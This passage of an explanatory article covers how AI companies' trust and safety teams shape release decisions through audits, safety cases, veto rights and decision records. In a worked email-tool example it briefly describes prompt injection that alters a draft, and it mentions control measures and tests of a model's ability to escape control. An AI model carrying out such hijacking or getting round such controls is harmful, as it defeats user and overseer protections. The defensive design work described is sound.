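# Accountability and transparency requirements before AI capabilities are released: how trust and safety teams build them into development

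## Trust and safety teams and the path from idea to release

Trust and safety is the work of protecting people from those who use online products to do harm. A company's trust and safety team writes the product's rules on harmful use, enforces them, investigates abuse and handles user reports. The field developed around social networks, marketplaces, games and dating apps. AI companies now have such teams too, sometimes under another name. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the team is called Safeguards and includes people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

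Before an AI company releases a new model or feature to more users, or lets it do more on their behalf, someone has to decide that it is ready. Trust and safety staff have long experience working out how people will abuse a product, but they do not always have much say in that decision. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 of these professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* and list "responsibility with limited autonomy" among the conditions that make the job harder.

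### What the teams do

*Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), divides trust and safety work by function. Content policy staff write the rules on what a product allows. Product policy staff adapt those rules to each product and advise its builders. Operations staff run the daily review of content, often through outside vendors, and take charge in a crisis. Engineers build the reporting forms, the review tools and the machine-learning models that find violations, while data scientists estimate how much abuse there is and whether enforcement reduces it. Investigators trace networks of abusers. Lawyers answer official requests and advise on existing and planned products, so the job description already includes some involvement before launch. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs. Shulruff and Menking point out that most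 people in the field are not content moderators.

The jobs are much the same at an AI company, though the material is different. Anthropic runs classifiers, models that each check conversations for one type of violation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text Claude receives with the user's words) or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Staff can then warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar series of escalating responses to attempts to obtain sexual material involving children. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the service removes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of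 the account and a report to the police.

A company in the United States that finds child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. The number of offenders may well be smaller, since OpenAI may file several reports on one user or image and also counts supplementary reports.

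For many other harms, including threats of violence, no law requires a report, so the company sets its own threshold. TSPA's *Law Enforcement Referral* recommends weighing how credible, specific and imminent the threat is, and whether police could act on it. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report that cites unnamed sources, says OpenAI makes roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year. It also says investigators pressed for many more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

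In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. The user went on to carry out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. The letter said OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the account under the new ones. Mint reports that employees urged a referral at the time and leaders decided against it. OpenAI faces lawsuits and the newspaper relied on anonymous sources, so it remains uncertain how clear the warning looked in June 2025. Either way, the outcome depended on a rule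 that OpenAI set itself, and a team can write such a rule and test it on hypothetical cases before a product has users.

### How the work differs from that of neighbouring teams

Several other groups inside an AI company also work on harm, and outsiders tend to call them all "AI safety". In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, Stamos (2026) distinguishes alignment, fairness, security, and trust and safety by the question each community cares about. AI companies also have lawyers and people who evaluate catastrophic risk.

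| Field | Main question | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | How will people misuse the product, and against whom? | Rules, enforcement, investigation, user reports |
| Alignment research | Does the system pursue the goals that its designers intend? | Training methods, study of a model's inner workings |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluation | Could the model help someone cause mass casualties, or escape control? | Tests of dangerous abilities |
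| Security | Can outsiders manipulate or steal the system? | Defence against attacks on the model and theft of it |
| Responsible AI | Is the system fair, reliable and understandable? | Bias tests, design principles, governance |
| Legal | What does the law require, and what liability follows? | Advice to product teams, replies to official requests |

Trust and safety work overlaps with that of neighboring teams. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues treat responsible AI as the upstream work of designing systems well and trust and safety as the operational practice that complements it, but they add that many of the jobs are alike. Anthropic's description of its Safeguards work includes testing whether a model gives real help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which elsewhere might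 be the job of a separate evaluation team. Anthropic also has a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science team, which publish research on emerging risks, and a compliance team that seeks outside certification.

Still, the distinction matters at launch. Evaluators of catastrophic risk look for rare and extreme harm, which is also the main concern of a company's frontier safety framework (its published policy on dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require). Fraud, harassment and spam are common but mostly fall below the thresholds in these frameworks, so a model could pass every test for weapons knowledge and still be very useful to a scammer.

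### The stages of development

A product begins when someone proposes a model or feature and decides roughly who it is for and what it will be able to access. Developers then gather text and images, and may filter out abuse material or weapons-related data. They train the model on the rest, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model for real work, before or without any public release. A limited release opens the model to selected customers or testers, and a general release opens it to anyone who accepts the terms.

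Later changes include new tools, revised instructions, looser or tighter filters and further training. Stamos presents the safety work as a pipeline of five steps: written principles, training, testing, deployment safeguards and live monitoring, with a feedback loop from the last step to the first. The loop matters because a product may change substantially in the months after it passes its tests.

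A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also roll back a release, which means withdrawing the new model or feature and restoring the earlier version. Developers largely lose this option when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run a copy that the developer can't patch or recall.

A release gate is a point on this path that a system may not pass until stated conditions are met and someone has signed off. In a staged release, the company opens the system to successively larger groups and decides again before each expansion. This in effect gives it several gates, and some experience of real use before the last one. The person who signs off accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This risk is never zero. For example, if a company fights spam by switching off a tool for accounts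 that show signs of misuse, some spam will go out before the signs appear.

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry body, recommends that companies bring trust and safety staff into product development early, name a team or manager as accountable for integrating their feedback, assess risks, keep the feedback going until launch and evaluate the product afterwards. This ordinary industry practice comes close to a release gate, but a manager who must integrate feedback "as appropriate" has to consider an objection without having to hold the launch until somebody has answered it.

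### New capabilities without a new model

Release gates need to cover more than new models, because the model only partly determines what a system can do, and to whom. In a release decision, a new feature, tool connection, user group or level of access can also count as a new capability.

One example of a tool connection is Anthropic's computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, where before it could only write. During evaluations before launch, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Distribution was the new risk, because a chatbot can write messages but cannot post them. Before launch, the company built new detection methods, protections against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document to hijack the model), and the option of disabling the tool for suspicious accounts without removing their access to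 the model.

A younger user group changes who might be harmed. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections and features for learning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Teenagers were already using ChatGPT, so the launch mostly changed the terms of their access. Even so, an answer about dieting or self-harm that is tolerable for an adult may be dangerous for a 13-year-old, so test results from adult use are not enough to show that the product is safe for teenagers.

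The third example is wider access. Anthropic says that under Project Glasswing it first gave its Mythos Preview model to launch partners for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Even if the model stays the same, each step adds people who might misuse it and accounts that an intruder might steal.

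### Accountability and transparency

Accountability means that a named person or body must justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. For a release, it must be clear who decides, on what evidence, to whom they answer, and what consequences can follow. A consequence can be a refusal to launch or an order to fix the filters rather than a punishment.

In its account of the computer use launch, Anthropic answers the second question fairly well, naming the risk that testing revealed and the controls that followed. It does not say who approved the launch, who could have stopped it, or what would have happened if the new controls had failed their tests. Anthropic may have had clear internal answers, but outsiders cannot hold anyone to answers the company has not given. O'Leary's letter to the Canadian minister is nearly the reverse case. There, a company justified a decision to a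 government and made public commitments as a result, but only after the shooting and eight months after the decision. A release gate is meant to obtain the justification before a capability is released.

Transparency means giving a stated audience the information it needs to check a claim. The audience has to be stated because each one needs different information or access. Staff who review a launch need the raw results, including the failures. A board needs to know what risk remains and what the alternatives are. A regulator needs proof that the company followed the procedure it promised or the law requires. An outside evaluator needs access to the model. The public needs enough information to judge whether to use the product and whether to believe the company about it, but not so much detail about a spam filter, for example, that spammers can work around it.

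Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, describes several of these channels. The company publishes a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, with each new model family. Every three to six months it also issues a Risk Report, which outside parties may review. That report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect board members. Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test the company's models, and employees can anonymously report breaches of its safety commitments. This is the company's own account, which shows that the channels exist but not that anyone has used them to change a launch.

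A company can be open with one audience about one subject without being open with other audiences or about other subjects. OpenAI publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC, for example, but the public cannot tell from that number how much the company missed or whether any particular feature was ready when it shipped.

### Why these teams want a part before launch

For most of its history, the trust and safety field responded to harm after it happened, with staff taking content down when users flagged it or the police called. Companies also tend to create the teams themselves late. Drawing on their experience at the video-call company Zoom, Maxim, Parecki and Cornett write in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* that such teams are usually "born in a crisis", and they quote an early member who was the entire team in the spring of 2020. Kelley and colleagues describe a shift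 since then towards building safety into a system's design.

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), a former trust and safety director, argues that adding safety after deployment is "exponentially costlier" than starting with it. She points out that social media companies let terrorist content circulate for years before they set up a shared database to identify it, and says AI products spread too fast for companies to learn that slowly again. She gives no figures, and "exponentially" is probably rhetorical, but it is plausible that adding safety later is harder, because after launch customers depend on the feature and every restriction takes something away from them. Before launch, safety work delays the release instead. Stamos (2026) notes in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design* that many executives see trust and safety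 as a cost centre that slows development, and large platforms cut their teams in 2024 and 2025.

The stronger argument is that the product itself can now make abusive images. On a social network, a user uploads an image made elsewhere, and the company can delete it and keep a hash, a digital fingerprint that catches further copies. When the product makes the image, the user has it at once, and deleting the conversation does not get it back. A new image also has no hash on file to match. Newer classifiers look at visual features instead, and Kumari reports OpenAI's claim that its own classifier finds about as many abusive images as before while sending reviewers 48 per cent fewer images. These classifiers help find the material, but only after somebody has made it.

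When a product can act, for example by sending a message or changing a file, there may be nothing to take down afterwards. The useful controls operate before the action, such as a refusal, a tool that stays switched off, or a requirement that the user approve each step, and engineers have to build them in. AI companies can also retrain the model, whereas platforms could only moderate their users. Anthropic's Safeguards staff work with the people who fine-tune Claude, and brought in ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that the model would respond with some nuance to people who talk about self-harm instead of simply refusing.

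The older work is still necessary, because before launch there are no user reports to read and no real abusers to watch. Vykhrest herself holds that the worst consequences are usually the ones nobody anticipated. Tests of single prompts would also miss some misuse, such as an automated influence operation made up of messages that each look harmless. Anthropic looks for such operations by having software summarise individual interactions and then examine the summaries for a whole account. A team that agrees to a launch therefore also has to decide what it will watch for afterwards and what would lead it to switch the feature off.

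## Proposals for who decides and what must be written down

A release gate needs someone who can block the release and a written account for that person to judge. Researchers have proposed ways to provide both, borrowing from electronics data sheets, corporate auditing and the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. The proposals are arguments about how a company should organise its decision, and they include little evidence that companies which follow them release safer products.

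### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that a record of one or two pages should accompany every released model. It has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version, licence and a contact address
- intended use, including uses for which the model is unsuitable
- factors that may change its performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
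- metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
- the data used to evaluate the model
- the data used to train it, as far as the developer can disclose this
- results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors
- ethical considerations, including possible harms and the steps taken against them
- caveats and recommendations.

The breakdown of results matters most, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. In one example, a smile detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than its overall results would suggest. Another example card compares two versions of a toxic-comment classifier, the first of which performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The cards were meant to serve software developers, buyers, policymakers and the people a model affects. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that cards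 had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models.

The model card comes too late to be the basis for a release decision. Mitchell and colleagues intend it to accompany a model after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the risks, and they do not design that review. The card's section on unsuitable uses mainly helps honest users, since it will not deter a fraudster. The system cards that AI companies now publish are longer and cover safeguards as well as the model, which suits a launch better because the model is only part of what the company releases.

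### An audit before launch

Several of the same researchers proposed using the model card earlier, as part of an audit during development. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage audit in which a dedicated team of employees examines a product and compares it with the company's own stated principles.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
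|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could hurt | From the product team: requirements and a statement of principles. From the auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system and the interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records are complete | From the product team: model cards and datasheets on the training data. From the auditors: a checklist |
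| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | From the auditors: test results and a chart of each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and propose changes | From auditors and engineers together: a plan to reduce the risks. From the auditors: a summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which staff go through a design asking how it could fail and what would follow. The auditors use the list to choose their tests, then revise it after seeing the results.

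Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit with two hypothetical products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit finds that the booth works less well for people whose expressions differ from the norm, including some autistic people. The company could train it on more varied faces, ask for consent on the screen and then go ahead. The second product is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The audit may lead the company to cancel this project.

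Under this design, the audit informs the company's leaders, who still decide. The paper raises the question of how close a model's performance for different groups must be before it is acceptable, but sets no figure. It also does not cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, and a new tool connection may look too minor to qualify. Because the audit uses the company's own principles as its standard, it may miss harms those principles leave out, such as fraud.

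### Who owns a risk and who checks the owner

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how AI companies could divide responsibility for risk into three lines, as banks commonly do. The first line is the people who build and sell a product, and they own its risks. Responsibility starts with the manager or research lead in charge and rises to an executive. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives because that dilutes it. The second line, typically risk, legal and compliance staff, helps the owners and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the first two and reports to the board.

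Trust and safety teams can span the first and second lines. Schuett puts legal staff in the second line if they only give support, and in the first if they are responsible for compliance. By the same reasoning, staff who build and run a spam filter belong in the first line, and colleagues who question whether a product is ready belong in the second. In a small company, the same people may do both jobs and end up judging their own filter. Schuett would mostly avoid giving second-line duties to ethics, policy and technical safety teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. That reason seems weaker for trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse every day.

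Raji and colleagues use "internal audit" to mean an examination of a product by the company's own employees. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses it to mean a permanent team, independent of senior management, that examines whether the company's whole approach to risk works. The head of this team tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. The board needs this second opinion because its non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The team might find that nobody tested for a certain ability, or that the people who trained a model also interpreted its test results.

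*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates and the power to override them among the things to audit. It cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, while even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. Internal auditors are therefore better able to check that the gates work than to judge every launch.

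The three lines model is widely used, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, though it is based on perceptions. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Schuett describes his own argument about AI companies as theoretical.

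### The safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for accepting that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It covers one system, unlike a company's safety framework, which sets policy for all its models. Buhl and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

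The basic parts of a safety case are a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim states how safe the system is and in what setting. The evidence includes material such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, a reader can't tell why success in the tests should mean the system is safe in use.

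*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent it, that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge the system safe. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so trust and safety teams can seldom argue that a system is incapable of harm and will have to rely on controls for most features.

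Suppose a company wants its chatbot to send email from a user's account. The main claim could be that the tool does not make spam or fraud materially easier when adult subscribers can write to at most 20 new recipients a day. This claim rests on three smaller ones.

The company first has to show that users cannot send spam in bulk. Its servers enforce a limit on sending, so a user cannot get around it by persuading the model to ignore its instructions. The evidence would come from staff trying to get around the limit, including by opening many accounts.

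The company must also show that outsiders cannot send mail by hiding instructions in a message that the chatbot reads. The user sees the recipient and text of each email and must press a button to send it. A hidden instruction might therefore alter a draft but could not send it. The evidence would include attempted attacks and a trial of whether users notice an altered draft, since the argument fails if they approve messages without reading them.

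Finally, the company claims it can stop abuse that gets past these controls. Recipients can report a message, and staff can switch off the tool for the sender. A timed drill would show how long this takes.

Setting out the case this way exposes a gap that a list of passed tests might not have shown. A romance fraudster may write to only a few victims and will approve every message, so neither the limit nor the approval step stops him. Reports may arrive only after a victim has lost money. The company could add a check for drafts that ask for money, narrow its claim to exclude this kind of fraud, or accept the risk openly.

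Feakins and colleagues would object that even this case starts too late. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is withdrawn. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of that work. Staff should identify hazards, remove those they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. A hazard log records each hazard and can name who is responsible for reducing it.

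The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The check on drafts would probably have been cheaper to build if trust and safety staff had raised the risk of romance fraud when someone first proposed the email tool.

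### Who can stop a launch

A safety case makes little difference if the reviewers who find a gap in it have no power over the launch. A company could give its trust and safety reviewers a right to advise, a veto, or a veto that the chief executive can overrule. It could also leave the launch decision to the board.

When reviewers only advise, the product's owner makes the decision. This is quick and keeps responsibility with the people who build the product, as the three lines model requires. But the owner can ignore the advice without consequence. An easy improvement would be to require the owner to answer every objection in writing before launch.

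If reviewers have a veto, the launch waits until they sign off. They are then likely to get answers, but they also share responsibility for the risk. People may blame them for harm they allowed and for revenue they delayed, while harm they prevented goes unnoticed. Some reviewers will block too much, and others will rarely use the veto because they have to keep working with the same product managers. A product team might also avoid review by calling a change minor, so the company needs a rule on what counts as a new capability.

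If the product team can appeal to the chief executive, an objection still stops the launch unless the chief executive overrules it in writing. Reviewers can raise a serious doubt without having to make the final decision. However, the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and may side with the product team every time. Appeals will also tend to be against refusals, because product managers have a reason to challenge those and nobody has the same reason to challenge approvals. Letting any reviewer appeal against an approval would help.

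Board approval gives the decision to people who can replace the chief executive. But directors cannot examine every new feature, and most of what they know comes from executives. They could require their approval only for models that cross a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. For other launches, they could receive a list of the objections the chief executive overruled.

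For ordinary features, a veto with appeal seems the best of these arrangements. The company can still go ahead when an objection is mistaken, but an identifiable person has to make that decision. The rules should also cover what happens if the reviewers have not finished by the launch date. The product will probably launch anyway if the reviewers can only advise, but it will wait if they have a veto. This default may matter more than the reviewers' formal powers, because teams are most likely to cut a review short when a deadline is close.

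### The decision record

Medical device makers in the United States must keep a design history file showing that they followed the required design procedures. Raji and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. Such a file may be long, so a release decision also needs a short record that people will read. It should have at least six entries. The example continues the invented case of the email tool, and its numbers are illustrative.

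| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The one person who answers for the decision | The head of the email product |
| Evidence | Tests and reviews, including failures and the version tested | In 2 of 400 attacks on version 3, a user sent an altered draft |
| Dissent | Objections in the objectors' own words, with the owner's reply | A fraud investigator wants a check on drafts that ask for money. The owner promises one within 60 days |
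| Residual risk accepted | The harm that may still occur, and to whom | Fraud against individuals by users who approve each message |
| Conditions for rollback | A measurable sign of trouble, and who may act on it | Five confirmed frauds in a week, after which the trust and safety lead can switch off the tool |
| Date of review | The day on which approval lapses unless the owner renews it | 90 days after launch |

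Objectors should record their dissent in their own words because the owner has a reason to soften it. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, outsiders had to rely on anonymous accounts of what OpenAI's employees had urged, and a dated record of their objections could have helped establish what they had said. The company should set the rollback condition before launch, when nobody yet has to defend the decision to release the feature. The person who monitors that condition should be able to act on it without the owner's permission.

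### Whether paperwork replaces judgement

Any of these documents can become a formality. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely approve what a company has already decided. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will also naturally look for reasons to believe it. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

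They reply that teams preparing a proper safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the problem of documents written at the last minute well, but a team can also be one-sided from the start. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", the argument for the opposite side. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities examined risk cases and rejected them. The dissent entry in a decision record is a more modest way to preserve the opposing argument.

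Model cards are especially easy to turn into a formality, because a developer can complete them after deciding to release. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its author. Even so, requiring separate results for different groups may lead a company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped. For audits, Raji and colleagues recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of asking yes-or-no questions. They also want the audit to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", because careful thought takes time that a product team may not want to spend.

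A related problem with the three lines model is that each reviewer may assume another has thought the risk through. Naming one owner for each risk partly addresses this. Schuett also wants internal auditors to attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had risk registers and written procedures but left known weaknesses unpatched before its 2017 data breach. They conclude that auditors must test the technical systems as well as the governance.

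A decision record is harder to treat as a formality when its entries can turn out to be wrong. An entry that sets a limit of five frauds a week makes a commitment, unlike "We will monitor for misuse." Lawyers may prefer the vaguer wording because a frank account of known risks could be used against the company in court, but a board that wants honest records will have to accept that legal risk.

### Whether a paid reviewer can be independent

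The other objection is that the company pays the people who are supposed to challenge it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Their main reply is that employees have better access. External auditors often have to work through a product's public interface after launch, while employees can inspect training data and earlier versions before the product harms anyone.

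In Schuett's view, internal auditors are independent because they report to the board. He admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. In his earlier article, he also notes a perception in other industries that internal auditors act too late and side with management. He attributes this to how companies set up the audit team and whom they appoint, and he also recommends outside checks.

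Gomez and colleagues say that auditors should work separately from the product and safety teams, have incentives that don't depend on a model's release, and observe a waiting period before auditing a control they helped to design. Trust and safety reviewers need similar protection, whether they have a veto or only advise. A formal veto may be of little use if the head of the product sets the reviewers' bonuses or can dismiss them.

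Hiring an outside firm does not fully solve the problem, because the company pays that firm too and may buy its consulting services. The company would also have to share sensitive information more widely. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Developers' own staff usually write model cards and safety cases, so those need independent judgement from their reviewers instead.

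These protections can make a reviewer independent of a product team, but not of the company's interests. If a rival is about to release a similar product, the board, the executives and the staff may all want to launch quickly. Schuett therefore argues that society should not rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and that regulation will eventually be necessary.

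## Trust and safety tasks at each stage of development

A reviewer who can stop a launch still has to rely on the evidence colleagues have gathered by then, and some protections are very hard to add late. For example, a company cannot easily remove what a model has learned from abuse images. Safety by design means working out how people could use a product to do harm, and building in protections while the design can still change.

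The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sets out three principles for the practice in *Safety by Design foundations*: the burden of safety should never fall on the user alone, users should keep their dignity and some control, and the company should be open and accountable. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, describes the regulator's policy as asking platforms to "eliminate harms before they occur", which no company could fully do. TSPA's *SbD* has the more modest aim of reducing and preventing harm where possible, and offering a remedy when it happens anyway.

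### What the guidance documents cover

The most detailed advice for trust and safety staff at AI companies covers only one harm, child sexual abuse. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Thorn, 2024) lists 23 measures for developing, deploying and maintaining a model, and rates the likely effect of each. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, wrote it with several companies and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people in responsible technology. According to Thorn (2024), ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the underlying principles in April 2024, and an eleventh joined that July. The companies promised to publish their progress but did not promise to adopt all 23 measures, and Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate".

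The other documents cover more kinds of harm in less detail. The eSafety Commissioner's *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures* suggests that any online service hold safety reviews at seven points, from the business case to maintenance, and include executives in them. DTSP's *Trust & Safety Best Practices Framework* has companies assign responsibilities and resources for product development, governance, enforcement and improvement.

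The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 profile applies them to twelve risks of generative AI, including abusive imagery and help with weapons. The framework describes results a company should achieve, including an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, and mostly leaves the method to the company.

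The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, charities and academics, tailors the advice in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* to three classes of model and four kinds of release. It separates minimum steps from further recommended ones. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists practices that the few companies building the most capable models can choose from.

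These organisations agree that safety work should begin early and continue after launch, and they largely agree that a company should reassess a product when it changes substantially. All the documents are voluntary, although the Australian Government (2024) expects online services to take reasonable steps to build safety into generative AI.

The guidance differs most clearly on what should happen when a model does badly. If a model fails the child-safety assessment, Thorn recommends that a company keep it off its platform until protections are in place. The Partnership on AI wants companies to set their own criteria for when not to release a model. The eSafety Commissioner's review process has no pass mark. A company could therefore follow much of this guidance without setting a standard that models must meet before release.

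### The tasks in order

The table combines the guidance with the stages of development described earlier. The gates are a suggested arrangement, because the guides rarely connect a task to one decision.

| Stage | Trust and safety task | Output | Gate it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | List likely abuses and the people they would hurt | Abuse list and safety requirements | Approval to build |
| Data and training | Choose what to exclude and turn the policy into examples | Data rules, training examples and a separate test set | Start of training, then approval for staff use |
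| Internal deployment | Check the logs and collect reports from staff | List of faults and a tested logging system | Approval for limited release |
| Limited release | Red-team with domain experts, open a reporting channel and measure reviewers' workload | Findings, fixes and a staffing plan | Approval for general release |
| General release | Monitor abuse and act on rollback triggers | Regular figures on abuse | Decision to continue, restrict or withdraw |
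| Later changes | Compare each change with a list of those that reopen the review | New assessment, or a recorded reason for skipping it | Approval of the change |

### The idea

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to edit photos that users upload. Vykhrest, the former trust and safety director, recommends asking at this point what could go wrong, who is vulnerable and what the worst case would be. A harassment investigator might think first of someone making fake nude images of a former partner, while a fraud specialist might think of altered receipts and identity cards.

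Many of the victims would never have used the product, so ordinary user research would miss them. The eSafety Commissioner recommends consulting people who have already suffered online abuse, or groups that can represent them, and studying abuse on other services. Vykhrest adds that companies should pay such people for their expertise.

The abuse list is more useful if it leads to requirements that engineers can test. In the example, the editor must refuse to undress a real person, even if the user asks in several small steps. Another requirement could set how quickly the system suspends an account after a confirmed violation. TSPA describes companies that put a safety section in the product requirements document, the specification a product team works from. The team then has to consider safety even if no specialist is invited to the meeting.

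At the first gate, the company decides whether to build the feature and in what form. It could, for example, limit the editor to lighting and backgrounds before anyone spends months on the riskier version. The UK government recommends a risk assessment before developers start work on a frontier model, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model that the company never meant to release.

### Data and training

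Thorn advises developers to avoid sources known for child abuse images, scan the remaining data for them, report what they find where the law requires it, and alert whoever compiled the dataset. An image model may also be able to combine things it learned separately, so Thorn recommends that developers of open-source models keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Thorn probably aims this advice at open-source models because developers cannot filter what people do with copies on their own computers.

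Thorn acknowledges that excluding too much data could make a model worse at unrelated tasks. The detection tools may also work unevenly, for example by missing abuse of dark-skinned children more often than abuse of light-skinned children, so staff need to test them on images of different groups.

Trust and safety staff also have to turn the written policy into examples. People may understand a rule such as "no sexualised edits of real people" as written, but a model needs many examples of permitted and prohibited edits. Removing a winter coat from a portrait is usually harmless. Changing the clothes in a holiday photograph may be harmless, or it may be the first of several steps towards a nude image. If experienced reviewers label these cases independently and disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and staff should revise it before engineers train the model on it.

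Staff train the model on some of the examples and should keep the rest for tests, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen without having learned the rule. The test set should also cover every language the product will launch in, since Thorn says companies should not offer a service in languages where they cannot protect users.

Staff can then compare the trained model with the requirements from the first stage. Before using it for real work, they need to know which requirements it still fails and who may use it in the meantime.

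### Internal deployment

Software companies often call this stage "dogfooding", and the eSafety Commissioner lists it as one way to find problems that planned tests missed. For example, employees who edit their own photos may find that the model refuses to retouch a picture of a swimming team.

Employees who test a product internally are less likely to discover how determined abusers will behave. They are adults, may speak only a few of the users' languages, and have little reason to attack their own product for weeks. A month of internal use without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the public will not abuse the product.

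This is still a good time to test the logs. After a real incident, an investigator will need to know which version of the model ran, what the user asked for, what the model produced and which safeguards activated. A colleague can stage a harmless mock violation and see whether the investigator can reconstruct it from the logs. Photographs in the logs are sensitive, so the company also has to decide who may see the logs and when to delete them.

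Employees need an easy way to report a fault, and somebody outside the product team should read the reports. Otherwise the people with a launch date to meet will decide alone which faults matter. The output for the next gate is a list of faults, each marked as fixed, accepted or still open.

### Limited release

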